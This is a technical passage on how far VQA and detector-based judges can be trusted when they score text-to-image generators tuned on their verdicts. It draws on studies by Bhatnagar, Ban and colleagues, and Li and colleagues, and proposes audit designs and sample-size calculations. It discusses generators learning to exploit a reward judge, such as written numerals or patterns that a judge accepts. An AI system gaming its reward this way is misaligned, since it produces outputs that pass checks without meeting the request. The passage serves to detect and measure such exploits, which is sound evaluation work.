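Developers still train generators on such verdicts. *Lens* (2026), for instance, has GPT-4.1-mini return 1 if an image "fully satisfies" a criterion and 0 if it "clearly fails". The instructions don't cover images in between, so the generator learns from whatever GPT-4.1-mini happens to accept.

The best-documented recent case with a human check comes from Ban and colleagues, who trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 on the checklist reward from Qwen3.6-27B together with a preference reward. They then entered both generators on Arena, where users choose between two images without knowing which model made them. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with its original version. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to winning about 53%, and this gain is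 only just outside the stated margins of error.

Votes have an advantage over a second judge because voters judge the whole image. Someone who dislikes a sunset in every image can vote against it even though no question mentions the light. But votes don't record why an image won. An attractive picture with five turtles may beat a dull one with the six the prompt asked for, so the votes can't show how often the checklist judge was right.

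The final test also can't separate the checklist's contribution from the preference reward's. Ban and colleagues trained their own preference model on about 5 million earlier votes from Arena, so the test measures much the same thing that this model was built to predict. They do have evidence that the preference reward alone was not enough. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev only for a preference reward, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. In their full method, the VQA judge therefore also guards against the generator exploiting the preference reward.

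Two parts of that method directly address habits that the prompt didn't request. The reward for leaving out unwanted content uses 26,000 extra questions about additions to the scene. Because a drift in style is hard to recognise in a single image, some detectors also compare the tuned generator's image with the untuned generator's image for the same prompt. Ban and colleagues use this comparison to catch images that have become more photographic although the prompt asked for a cartoon. It would also expose a habit of sunset lighting, if someone had thought to ask about the light. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that marks the checklist, also produces the detectors' verdicts.

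## A study with human labels on selected and trained images

Bhatnagar measured several judges' errors against human labels on two kinds of optimised image, both from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each of 398 prompts, the untuned generator made 16 images and a picker chose one (the picked image). A tuned version of the generator made a single image for the same prompt (the trained image). People labelled both images.

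InternVL3.5-8B selected from the 16 images by ranking them on its probability of answering "yes" to VQAScore's question. The Flow-GRPO team, which adapted GRPO to this type of generator, had trained the tuned version on GenEval's detector-based reward with a small KL penalty. No generator in the study was trained on a VQA judge. The study shows how VQA judges perform on images selected by another vision-language model, and how a detector-based judge performs on images from a generator tuned on a similar reward.

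Bhatnagar's VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, was not used in selection or training. It answered separate yes/no and "how many" questions about each image. The detector-based judge found objects with OWLv2, which was also not used in training, and applied GenEval's rules and CLIP colour classifier.

The 398 prompts follow GenEval's templates, but none were in the tuned generator's training data. Of these, 258 use objects that the reward can recognise but combine them in harder ways than the training prompts did, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects that the reward can't recognise. Across both groups, 79 prompts specify a position and 167 are of types that specify a colour, and some specify both.

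### The labels and the plan

Three people labelled the images. None of them was an author or knew the study's hypotheses. They saw each image with a few statements taken from its prompt, such as "the laptop is green" and "the laptop is left of the pizza". An image counted as correct only if the labeller marked every statement true. The labellers did not know which generator had made each image. One of them tried to guess the generator for 48 images and got 20 right, no better than chance.

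Written rules covered the doubtful cases:

- An object counts if an ordinary viewer who has not read the prompt would recognise it, even if it is oddly placed.
- A colour must cover most of the object's visible surface. A red plate does not make a pizza red, and the colour of a traffic light is that of its housing.
- "Left of" means beside the other object on that side, and not in front of it or inside it.
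- Partly hidden objects count towards a total, but pictures and reflections of objects do not. Two fused objects count as two only if each is recognisable as a whole.

Under these rules a written "3" can't replace three objects, and a bent racket passes if people still recognise it.

Bhatnagar ran two checks that compared selected images with trained ones. Most images in the checks have only one label, so the results depend on the labellers judging alike. In the first check, two of the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 images that both labelled (kappa 0.95), and in the second on 130 of 133 (0.94). The remaining labeller, who supplied 160 of the 796 labels in the first check, agreed with one of the others on 93 of 100 images (0.84). For comparison, pairs of annotators in *GenEval* agreed on 88% of images. Agreement was lower before there were rules for colours and counts. On 407 images from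 prompts that only one of the generators seemed able to solve, two labellers agreed on 361 (0.68), and they disagreed mostly about colour.

Bhatnagar planned only some of the analyses in advance. Before generating any test image, Bhatnagar fixed one main test, which compared how often picked and trained images were correct, counting an image as correct only if both automatic judges accepted it. Trained images scored 9.3 points higher. They led by 9.6 points under the detector-based judge alone but trailed by 2.0 points under Qwen3-VL-8B alone, and this disagreement prompted the first human check. Bhatnagar wrote the plan for that check after the main result, but it did list the judges' acceptance rates on correct and wrong images among the results to report. Bhatnagar fixed the plan for the second check before drawing its images, but its planned test compares the two kinds of image, not the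 judges. The analyses of colour and of additional judges were unplanned. All the plans are time-stamped entries in a private repository, so they are weaker evidence of advance planning than a public registration.

### People found a lead that the VQA judge missed

The table gives the share of images that people and the two judges called correct. A negative difference means that the trained images scored higher.

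| Judged by | Picked, first check | Trained, first check | Difference | Picked, second check | Trained, second check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 78.1% | 74.6% | +3.5 |
| Detector-based judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 58.5% | 68.8% | −10.3 |

The second check is the stronger evidence for the human result, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 11.1 points for the trained images' lead. It is not fully independent of the first check, because it uses the same prompts and Bhatnagar drew both sets from the same stored images. As a result, 140 of its 398 picked images had already appeared in the first check.

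Averaged over the two checks, Qwen3-VL-8B understated the trained images' lead over the selected images by 8.0 points (95% interval 4.6 to 11.6), and the detector-based judge overstated it by 4.5 points (0.6 to 8.4). Qwen3-VL-8B came no closer to the human labels when a larger model selected the images. In the second check, people scored the images selected by a 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model 2.3 points below the trained images, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored them 7.3 points above.

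The average also combines two groups of prompts with very different results. On the 79 prompts that ask for a position, people found the trained images ahead by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second. On the other 319, the picked images were about 2 points ahead both times, which is within the margin of error.

### Wrong picked images that VQA judges accept

Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 95% of the correct images in both the picked and trained groups in the first check, and 93% to 94% in the second. Its scores didn't show the trained images' lead because it wrongly accepted more of the picked images. In the first check, it accepted 41 of the 118 picked images that people called wrong, but only 18 of the 96 wrong trained images. In the second, it accepted 47 of 115 wrong picked images and 6 of 89 wrong trained images.

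Bhatnagar then had two more VQA judges mark the same images. Idefics3-8B comes from a different developer and contains a Llama language model, whereas the picker and the original judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, both contain Qwen3 language models. Qwen3-VL-32B is four times as large as the original judge. The table gives false-pass rates, with the detector-based judge for comparison.

| Judge | Picked, first check | Trained, first check | Picked, second check | Trained, second check |
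|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% | 35.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% | 35.7% | 7.9% |
| Detector-based judge | 13.6% | 9.4% | 16.5% | 6.7% |

All three VQA judges accepted about a third or more of the wrong picked images, so neither a different model family nor a larger model solved the problem. A stricter threshold didn't solve it either. Bhatnagar raised Qwen3-VL-8B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.82, the value that best matched an earlier set of human labels. In the second check, this lowered the false-pass rate from 40.9% to 40.0% on picked images and from 6.7% to 5.6% on trained ones, a difference of one image in each group. The judge gave nearly all of its mistaken passes a high probability.

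The rates for trained images are less stable. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 18.8% to 6.7% between the checks, and these rates are based on fewer than 100 wrong images each time. Labelling may also have contributed to the drop. The labeller who took part only in the first check was stricter than one of the others on an earlier set of images, and a labeller who fails borderline images makes some of the judge's correct passes look false.

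Bhatnagar attributes the difference between picked and trained images to selection. The picker chose each picked image over 15 others, so when a picked image is wrong, its mistake tends to be one that a vision-language model overlooks. Research on language models makes this plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If this also holds for judging images, a better VQA judge from another developer may still share many of a good picker's mistakes.

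Bhatnagar reports the false-pass rate for each judge but not how much their errors overlap. The three judges could have accepted the same wrong images, or each could have accepted a different third of them. In the second case, requiring all three to agree would remove most of the errors.

Bhatnagar cites one comparison as a sign that similarity between picker and judge matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored the picked images 2.0 points above the trained ones when InternVL3.5-8B was the picker, but 1.2 points below them with Gemma-3-12B and 2.5 points below with the original VQAScore model. But these two models are also worse pickers. Under the rule that requires both automatic judges to accept an image, their results were 2.1 and 4.6 points lower than InternVL3.5-8B's, compared with 3.2 and 4.5 points lower under Qwen3-VL-8B alone, so similarity can explain little of the difference.

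### Selection or a different kind of mistake

The wrong picked images and the wrong trained images also come from different prompts. This breakdown of the first check follows from the accuracy that Bhatnagar reports for each type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Wrong picked images | Wrong trained images |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 40 (34%) | 11 (11%) |
| Two kinds of object, each with a count | 38 (32%) | 49 (51%) |
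| All others | 40 (34%) | 36 (38%) |

Half of the wrong trained images are for prompts that ask for counts of two kinds of object, such as "three books and four bottles". The reward's training prompts asked for a count of only one kind, which may be why the tuned generator does badly on these. Qwen3-VL-8B is good at counting small numbers of objects. In an earlier test, it counted correctly in 47 of 50 images of the kind the study used to check counts of five. The wrong trained images may therefore be easier for it to reject than the images they are compared with, whether or not a picker chose those images.

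The judge and people differ most on position prompts. In the first check, people called 29 more trained images than picked images correct on these prompts, but Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 5 more. That gap of 24 images equals the net gap across all prompts in that check. In the second check, position prompts account for 23 of the net gap of 40 images.

Some of these false passes may come from a looser reading of the prompt. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted a wrong image that shows a mouse lying in a bowl. Under the labelling rules, a position is wrong if one object is inside the other, but a question such as "is the mouse left of the bowl?" does not include that rule. The judge may have located both objects correctly but applied a different meaning of "left of". A more precise question might prevent such passes, as it might for the written time on the clock.

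A VQA judge can also understate the difference between two generators when nobody has used it to select or tune anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, tested this on counting. They generated images of seven kinds of object, such as chairs, drawer fronts and clover leaflets, with Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, and had people record the counts. They then ran VQA judges from the Qwen and Gemma families, varying whether the judges were given worked examples and whether they could reject an image as uncountable. In every set-up, the difference between the two generators was 7.5 to 25.0 points smaller under the VQA judge than under the human counts. When they added a third generator, Z-Image, all four set-ups they tried ranked it and FLUX.2-dev in the opposite order from people.

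Larger commercial models had this problem too. GPT-5.5 gave the right count for only 60% of the clover images that people considered countable. Li and colleagues chose clover and one other object for this test because both were hard, so the figure does not measure GPT-5.5's counting in general. The main human labels also come from one of the paper's authors, although a second annotator agreed on the pass/fail label for 95% of a sample of 280 images.

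Some shrinkage is unavoidable for any judge that makes mistakes. If its error rates are the same for both generators,

difference under the judge = (share of correct images accepted − false-pass rate) × true difference

In Bhatnagar's first check, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 95% of correct images and 28% of wrong ones overall. If those rates had applied equally to picked and trained images, its scores would have put the trained images 3.7 points ahead of the picked ones, compared with the 5.5 points that people found. Its scores actually put the trained images 0.5 points behind, and the 4.2-point gap between the expected and actual results comes from its higher false-pass rate on picked images. In the second check, the same calculation gives an expected lead of 4.4 points for the trained images, but the judge's scores put them 3.5 points behind.

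### Correct picked images that the detector-based judge rejects

The detector-based judge had a different fault. In the first check, it accepted 89.7% of the correct trained images but only 78.9% of the correct picked ones. In the second, it accepted 86.7% and 75.6%. It therefore rejected correct picked images about twice as often as correct trained ones, which overstated the trained images' lead.

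Most of this gap comes from the colour check. In the first check, the judge rejected 14.3% of the correct picked images because of a colour, compared with 6.6% of the correct trained ones, and this difference of 7.7 points is 71% of the total gap. Most of the rest comes from the judge miscounting objects, which it did in 9 correct picked images and 2 correct trained ones. The judge can be far stricter than people about colour. On prompts with three coloured objects, people passed 72% of the picked images, while the rule that requires both judges to agree passed 28%.

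The most obvious possible cause is the CLIP classifier, which this judge shares with the reward. A generator trained to satisfy that classifier may have learned to produce colours in a way that the classifier recognises easily. Bhatnagar tested this by replacing the classifier with SigLIP, a separately trained model, and leaving the rest of the judge unchanged. For each judge, the table gives the percentage of correct trained images it accepted minus the percentage of correct picked images it accepted, in percentage points. A score of 0 means that the judge accepted both kinds at the same rate.

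| Judge | Colour prompts, first check | Colour prompts, second check | Other prompts, first check | Other prompts, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-based, CLIP colours | 22.8 | 23.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Detector-based, SigLIP colours | 20.6 | 12.6 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Idefics3-8B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.5 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The new classifier reduced the difference on colour prompts by only 2 points in the first check and about 10 in the second. The bias therefore seems to come largely from the method of cutting out each detected object and naming its colour. VQA judges, which receive the whole image, showed much less of it. The tuned generator may have learned colours that are easy to name from a cut-out object, but Bhatnagar did not test this. Object size does not explain the bias, because both judges accept images with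 large objects more often and the trained images have smaller objects.

The reward itself had the largest gap of any judge between its acceptance rates for correct trained images and correct picked ones. On the 258 prompts whose objects it can recognise, and with the image compression used in training, it accepted 81% of correct trained images and 59% of correct picked ones in the first check, and 83% and 57% in the second. It gave the trained images leads of 16 and 17 points on these prompts, while people found leads of 6 and 7. GenEval's official code, which uses the same detector and colour classifier, erred in the same direction but by less.

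These figures also show how a judge performs on images from a generator tuned against it, which the studies of VQA judges do not report. The reward accepted 9.9% of the tuned generator's wrong images in the first check and 4.7% in the second, compared with 14.2% and 15.4% of the wrong images among those picked. So there is no sign that the generator learned to produce wrong images that the reward accepts. This is consistent with the reweighting formula, which compares a tuned generator with random images from the untuned one rather than with picked images. Much of the gain in the reward also appeared under other judges. Tuning raised the average log-odds of a correct image by 2.23 according to the reward, and by 1.90 when both of Bhatnagar's automatic judges had to accept the image.

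GenEval's detector also wrongly failed images in *EPIC* (2026), a method that controls generation to satisfy each part of a prompt. The official evaluator failed 227 of its images, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those (84%) to be correct. But no person checked these verdicts. If GPT-5.5 is as lenient as the VQA judges in Bhatnagar's study, the true share is lower.

### Agreement was higher on the trained images

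Bhatnagar reports separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong images, and these are enough to reconstruct overall agreement. In the first check, people called 280 picked images correct and 118 wrong. The detector-based judge accepted 221 of the correct ones and rejected 102 of the wrong ones:

(221 + 102) / 398 = 81%

For the trained images, it accepted 271 of 302 correct ones and rejected 87 of 96 wrong ones:

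(271 + 87) / 398 = 90%

The same calculation for the other judges gives this table:

| Judge | Picked, first check | Trained, first check | Picked, second check | Trained, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-based judge | 81% | 90% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86% | 92% | 83% | 94% |
| Idefics3-8B | 81% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 92% | 82% | 94% |

All four judges agreed with people more often about the trained generator's images than about the selected ones. The trained generator's images were correct slightly more often, but that does not explain the detector-based judge's higher agreement. If its error rates had been the same as on the selected images, its agreement would have stayed at 81%.

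A verdict of "correct" from Qwen3-VL-8B was also more reliable for trained images than for selected ones. Among the images it accepted, people judged 13% of the selected images wrong in the first check and 15% in the second, compared with 6% and 2% of the trained images.

These results don't support a general claim that tuning a generator makes judges less accurate. Agreement is lower on images that a vision-language model had selected from the *untuned* generator's output. A generator tuned on a VQA judge could still behave quite differently from one tuned on a detector, because it would be rewarded for the VQA judge's mistakes.

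A judge can look more accurate on ordinary images than on selected ones. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which studies how the order of objects in a prompt biases their placement, used human labels on 2,400 images, drawn uniformly from the output of nine generators, to choose between four VQA judges. Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with a kappa of 0.81. In Bhatnagar's study, the reconstructed kappa for the same model is 0.77 and 0.83 on trained images, but 0.65 and 0.57 on selected ones. The tasks differ, and *Order Is Not Layout* used three labels instead of two, so the gap between the studies does not measure the effect of selection. Still, the result on the uniform sample did not reveal the lower agreement on selected images. Similarly, in the work of Yin and colleagues, a threshold set on single images did not control the errors of a search.

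### The missing figure for random untuned images

Whether selection raised Qwen3-VL-8B's false-pass rate depends on how often the judge accepts random wrong images from the untuned generator. If it accepts 15% of them, selection probably raised the rate a lot. If it accepts 35%, selection added almost nothing, and the generator's mistakes with positions could explain most of the difference between the selected and trained images.

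In a third human check, people labelled one random untuned image for each of the 398 prompts and called 58.0% correct, which leaves 167 wrong images. Bhatnagar does not report how often each judge accepted these 167, but the study also ran the judges on the untuned images, so the existing data should be enough to calculate the rate.

The published results allow a rough comparison of false fails, but only for the rule that requires both judges to accept an image. This rule accepts 41.2% of random untuned images on average, so even if all of those were correct, it would accept at most about 71% of the images that people call correct. In the first check, it accepted 78% of the correct picked images and 87% of the correct trained ones. For 80 of the 398 prompts, the labeller who supplied 160 labels to the first check also marked a random untuned image. On those prompts, the rule accepted 78%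 of the correct random images, 83% of the correct picked ones and 90% of the correct trained ones. Selection and training were therefore both associated with fewer false fails, which is the direction the reweighting formula predicts.

The 80 prompts are too few to compare false passes between the random, selected and trained images. The reported percentages imply that the two-judge rule accepted 1 of 34 wrong images in the random set, 1 of 20 in the selected set and none of 19 in the trained set. These counts also don't isolate the VQA judge's errors, because the detector-based judge rejects many of the wrong images that the VQA judge accepts.

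The third check also tested selection by the judges themselves. For each prompt, Bhatnagar went through the untuned images in random order and kept the first one that both judges accepted. When the search covered up to eight images per prompt, people judged 8.4% of the selected images wrong, and about one in five of those for position prompts. In an earlier check of 50 test images that both judges had accepted, all 50 were correct, which would be unlikely if the error rate were above about 6%. The higher error rate among the selected images fits the prompt reweighting that Yin and colleagues describe.

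These errors were not visible in the totals because errors in the opposite direction almost cancelled them. When both judges approved none of the eight images, the method kept the first image, and people called some of those correct. The method succeeded on 68.8% of prompts according to the judges and 69.8% according to people.

People who looked through the same eight images found a correct one for 79.1% of the prompts, which equals the share of trained images they called correct. For 37 prompts, the eight images included a correct one but the judges chose a wrong one. The comparison with trained images may favour the untuned generator somewhat, because the labeller had up to eight chances per prompt to pass a wrong image by mistake. On position prompts, people found a correct image among the eight only 52% of the time, while a single trained image was correct 92% of the time, so better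 judging could not have closed that gap.

### Runs that nobody labelled

Bhatnagar also tested a Flow-GRPO version trained on the same reward without a KL penalty. By the rule that requires both judges, it was correct on 58.1% of prompts, compared with 68.5% for the version with the penalty, and the picked images matched it. Most of the drop was on prompts that do not ask for a position.

The two judges' scores differed slightly more for this version. Its images scored 3.5 points higher than the picked ones with the detector-based judge but 11.5 points lower with Qwen3-VL-8B, a gap of 15 points, compared with 12 for the version with the penalty. A wider gap would be expected if the generator had learned to exploit the detector-based reward, but 3 points is a small change and people labelled none of these images. The runs may also differ in other ways, such as the length of training.

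The judges disagree in the same way on images from FLUX.1-dev. Bhatnagar compared images that InternVL3.5-8B had picked from 16 candidates with images from a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned on the GenEval reward. The detector-based judge scored the tuned version 9.2 points higher, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored it 0.3 points lower. Bhatnagar chose images for a human check, but nobody has labelled them, so it is unknown whether the judges make the same errors on this generator.

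## How to test whether a judge has lost accuracy on tuned images

A direct test compares the judge's answers with human labels on random images from one generator, before and after the generator is trained to satisfy the judge. Neither *DreamSync* nor Bhatnagar reports a VQA judge's error rates before and after such training, but a team that has trained a generator this way could measure them with a few hundred to a few thousand labels.

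### Collecting the images and labels

1. Choose prompts that the generator did not see in training, and sort them into types (counts, colours, positions) before drawing any images.
2. Have the untuned and tuned generators each draw one image per prompt, with the same settings and random seed. Keep every image, including those the judge rejects.
3. Run the training judge on all the images, with the questions and threshold used in training.
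4. Shuffle the images, hide the generator and the judge's verdict, and have people mark each requirement of the prompt as met, not met or uncertain, following written rules.
5. For each generator and each type of prompt, count how many correct images the judge rejects and how many wrong images it accepts.

The prompts should be hard enough that the tuned generator still makes mistakes, but easy for people to check. They should also include cases where an exploit would be visible, such as counts and times on a clock.

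In step 3, even the layout of the judge's input can affect the result. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B worked examples with pictures. When the software put the pictures ahead of the text, away from their labels, kappa fell from 0.69 without examples to 0.33 with them. When each picture stayed next to its label, the examples made little difference. If a software update changes the layout between two tests, a resulting drop in kappa could be mistaken for a loss of accuracy caused by tuning.

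In step 4, one person should label both images for a prompt, as in Bhatnagar's first check, so that a strict labeller affects both generators equally. The labelling rules should also be set before labelling starts. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) collected about 100,000 human annotations using four labelling templates and found that a result from one template may not hold with another. Bhatnagar saw this on a small scale when the number of prompts that only the untuned generator could solve rose from 3 to 5 after the labellers agreed on how to read doubtful colours and counts.

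The rules must also cover doubtful images. Li and colleagues counted them as failures, as did Yin and colleagues. Any doubtful image the judge accepts is then a false pass, which it would not be under a more generous rule. Reporting the false-pass rate with and without the doubtful images shows how much this choice affects the rate.

Labelling mistakes distort the measured false-pass rate most when the generator is good. Suppose it produces 2,000 images, 1,900 of them correct, and the judge accepts 15 of the 100 wrong ones. If people mislabel 2% of the correct images as wrong, that adds 38 images to the wrong group, and the judge will accept about 36 of them. The false-pass rate then appears to be 51 out of 138, or 37%, when it is really 15%.

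A second person should check every image that the first person called wrong, mixed with some that the first called correct. Rechecking only the images on which the first person and the judge disagreed would favour the judge, because any changed label would raise the judge's measured accuracy.

### Why accepted images and overall agreement mislead

The next table shows an invented case in which the false-pass rate doubles. Each generator draws 100 images.

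| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images accepted | 38 of 40 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong images accepted | 9 of 60 | 6 of 20 |
| False-pass rate | 15% | 30% |
| Precision of a pass | 81% | 93% |
| Overall agreement | 89% | 90% |

Precision and overall agreement hide the judge's loss of accuracy because the generator improved. Labelling only the accepted images would measure only precision, because it leaves out the wrong images that the judge rejected.

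The test needs a separate false-pass rate for each type of prompt because tuning changes the mix of remaining mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of wrong images on position prompts and 10% on counting prompts, both before and after tuning. If the untuned generator's mistakes are split equally between the two types, the overall false-pass rate is 25%. If tuning fixes most of the counting mistakes, leaving 80% of the remaining mistakes on position prompts, the overall rate rises to 34% even though neither separate rate has changed. Averaging the separate rates with the same weights for both generators removes this effect.

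### How many images to label

The sample size depends on the number of wrong images. To detect a rise in the false-pass rate from f₁ to f₂ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each generator needs about

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)))² / (f₂ − f₁)²

wrong images, where m is the average of f₁ and f₂. Power is the chance that the test finds a rise of this size if there is one. For a rise from 15% to 30%, n is 121. If 80% of a generator's images are correct, people have to label about 605 to find 121 wrong ones.

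| Rise in false-pass rate | Wrong images per generator | Labels if 40% are wrong | Labels if 20% are wrong | Labels if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 51% | 26 | 65 | 130 | 260 |
| 15% to 30% | 121 | 303 | 605 | 1,210 |
| 15% to 20% | 906 | 2,265 | 4,530 | 9,060 |

A small test would detect a large loss of accuracy, like the rise to 51% in the earlier worked example, but detecting a rise of 5 points takes thousands of labels. Each type of prompt needs that many labels of its own, so a test with enough images overall may have too few to detect a loss of accuracy on prompts about positions.

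The untuned generator usually makes more mistakes, which reduces the number of labels needed. If 60% of its images and 20% of the tuned generator's are wrong, 380 labels for each generator are enough to detect a rise from 15% to 30% in the share of wrong images that the judge accepts.

The judge's own verdicts can reduce the number further, because they cost little to collect. Let A be the share of images that the judge accepts, P the precision of a pass, and Q the share of rejected images that people call wrong. Then

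false-pass rate = A(1 − P) / (A(1 − P) + (1 − A)Q)

A can come from thousands of unlabelled images, so people only need to label images to estimate P and Q. For the tuned generator in the invented case, this gives the same precision with just over a quarter fewer labels.

Drawing several images from one prompt gives less information than drawing the same number from different prompts. If the judge's verdicts on wrong images for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, four such images give about as much information as two from different prompts.

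### Ruling out other causes

The false-pass rate can rise after tuning even if the generator has not learned to exploit the judge, because a better generator may make mistakes that are harder to see. An untuned generator asked for six turtles might draw two, and a tuned one might draw five. Comparing the judge's verdicts only on images with the same mistake, such as one turtle too few, would remove much of this difference in difficulty.

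Judges can also become less accurate on images from newer generators, even when nobody trained those generators to satisfy the judges. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval's absolute error has reached 17.7% on current generators. Unfamiliar artistic styles are one likely cause, but *DynEval* also shows that evaluators score distorted or implausible images too highly.

Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to drift less than VQAScore because it combines judgements on simple elements, but they did not validate it on images from a generator trained to raise its Soft-TIFA score.

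The counting audit by Li and colleagues shows how large an effect the generator alone can have. People passed 25.4 percentage points more of Qwen-Image-2512's images than of FLUX.2-dev's. The gap shrank to 16.3 points even with the combination of judge and instructions that agreed best with people on single images, which was Qwen3.5-27B with worked examples and the option to reject an image. It shrank to 0.4 points when a Gemma 4 model was given the same instructions.

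When Z-Image was added to the comparison, people ranked it above FLUX.2-dev, by 71.3% to 66.6%. The judge, Qwen3.5-4B, scored FLUX.2-dev higher by 3.1 to 6.4 points, depending on the instructions. Its scores for Z-Image were within 2.6 points of people's, so the reversal came from the judge overrating FLUX.2-dev.

Much of the trouble came from traffic lights. When asked for them, FLUX.2-dev often put several signal heads on one pole, and people considered only 84 of its 540 images countable, compared with 474 of 540 for Qwen-Image-2512. Some judges' pass rates on the FLUX.2-dev traffic-light images were over 70 points higher than people's. Removing the traffic lights changes how both people and the judge rank the generators. Li and colleagues warn that the human ranking of Z-Image and FLUX.2-dev might not hold on a wider set of prompts.

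They propose reporting how far a judge distorts each comparison:

distortion = (difference between generators under the judge) − (difference under people)

They recommend calling the comparison unresolved if the uncertainty in this figure is larger than the comparison can tolerate. A developer can use the same figure to check a reported gain from tuning, but it does not measure whether the judge has become worse at spotting mistakes. In the invented case above, the judge's acceptance rate rises 35 points, from 47% to 82%, while people see a gain of 40 points. The distortion is −5 points, so the judge understates the improvement even though its false-pass rate has doubled.

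Training a second copy of the generator on a different judge would separate optimisation from these other causes more cleanly. Both judges then mark images from both copies, and people label them. The false-pass rates might look like this (again invented):

| Images from | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 15% | 15% |
| Copy trained on judge A | 35% | 22% |
| Copy trained on judge B | 22% | 35% |

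Both judges lose 7 points on images from the copy trained on the other judge. Mistakes that are harder to spot, a new style or errors that the judges share could explain that loss. Each judge loses a further 13 points only on images from the copy trained on it, so those 13 points are the best estimate of the loss specific to the training judge. The two copies should be about equally accurate when people mark their images, since otherwise their mistakes may differ in difficulty.

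### Signals that need fewer labels

Labelling hundreds of images for every saved version of a generator would be expensive. Cheaper checks can show when a full test is worth running, but each can detect only some kinds of exploit.

| Signal | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while a held-out score stalls | Errors specific to the training judge, including pixel patterns that people can't see | Written answers or merged objects that both judges accept |
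| Two judges disagree on more images | The same errors, even when they cancel out in the averages | Errors that both judges make |
| Answers conflict when the question is reworded or negated | A tendency to say "yes", and some loose readings | A written "six", which can produce consistent answers |
| A pass disappears when the text is covered | Written answers | Malformed objects and invisible patterns |
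| The judge can't point to evidence for its answer | Written answers and many wrong counts | Ambiguous objects that still look acceptable when marked |

#### Comparing the training score with a held-out score

A held-out judge's score can rise more slowly than the training judge's even when the images exploit neither judge. Suppose the training judge accepts 95% of correct images and 15% of wrong ones, and a weaker held-out judge accepts 90% and 30%. If the share of correct images rises by 20 percentage points, the training score rises by 16 points and the held-out score by 12. A held-out score that stops rising while the training score still climbs is a stronger sign of an exploit, provided the held-out score has room to rise.

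Ban and colleagues saw this kind of divergence when they trained on a preference reward alone. It shows that the training score is no longer a good guide to what the other measure captures, but not which images are responsible.

A scorer built from a different kind of model could serve as a check on a VQA judge, because it may make different mistakes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built one from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons between images. It scores the compressed representation in which the generator works, called the latent, instead of the finished pixels. They designed it mainly as a training reward that takes less compute.

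The scorer predicts which image people prefer, so its score could fall because the images became uglier, even if the VQA judge was still right about their content. The scorer may also share weaknesses with the generator if both were built from the same model.

The scorer can add noise to a latent and combine its scores at several noise levels. Noise will probably lower a high score that depends on a fine pattern, whereas a score that depends on a large written number should stay high under moderate noise. Comparing the scores at each noise level could therefore help to find invisible exploits and tell them apart from written numbers.

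#### Looking at individual disagreements

A judge's average score can match people's even when many of its individual verdicts differ from theirs. In the counting audit, the Gemma 4 model that nearly erased the difference between two generators gave an overall pass rate within 3 points of people's, because its false passes and false fails largely cancelled out. Its kappa was only 0.28.

Two automatic judges should be compared image by image. If both give pass/fail verdicts and disagree on 12% of the images, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates must add up to at least 12%. The disputed images are also a good place for people to look for a new exploit. Labels on those images alone can't give a false-pass rate, though, because they leave out every wrong image that both judges accept.

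Asking the same judge again catches few of its mistakes. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) compared a judge's answers to easy questions with human answers in *GenOlympiad*, a benchmark of 801 difficult prompts. The judge's answers matched the human ones 94.7% of the time with one query and 95.3% with a majority vote over three, so most of its mistakes were ones it repeats.

A second judge can also look for changes that the prompt's questions do not cover. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* asked InternVL3.5-38B four yes/no questions about unrequested styles in 400 training images from the start of each round and in the final test images. Checking the training images can reveal a growing preference for sunset light during training.

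#### Rewording and negating the question

A reliable judge should give opposite answers to "are there six turtles?" and "is the number of turtles different from six?". Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. A more thorough test is to ask about every plausible number. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B on 1,140 countable images from Qwen-Image-2512, asking "are there exactly k?" for each number k. An ideal judge would answer "yes" for only one number.

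The judge answered 97.1% of the individual questions correctly. But it accepted the right number and no other on only 90.4% of the images:

| Numbers the judge accepted | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Only the correct number | 90.4% |
| None | 2.6% |
| Several | 1.8% |
| Only one, and it was wrong | 5.2% |

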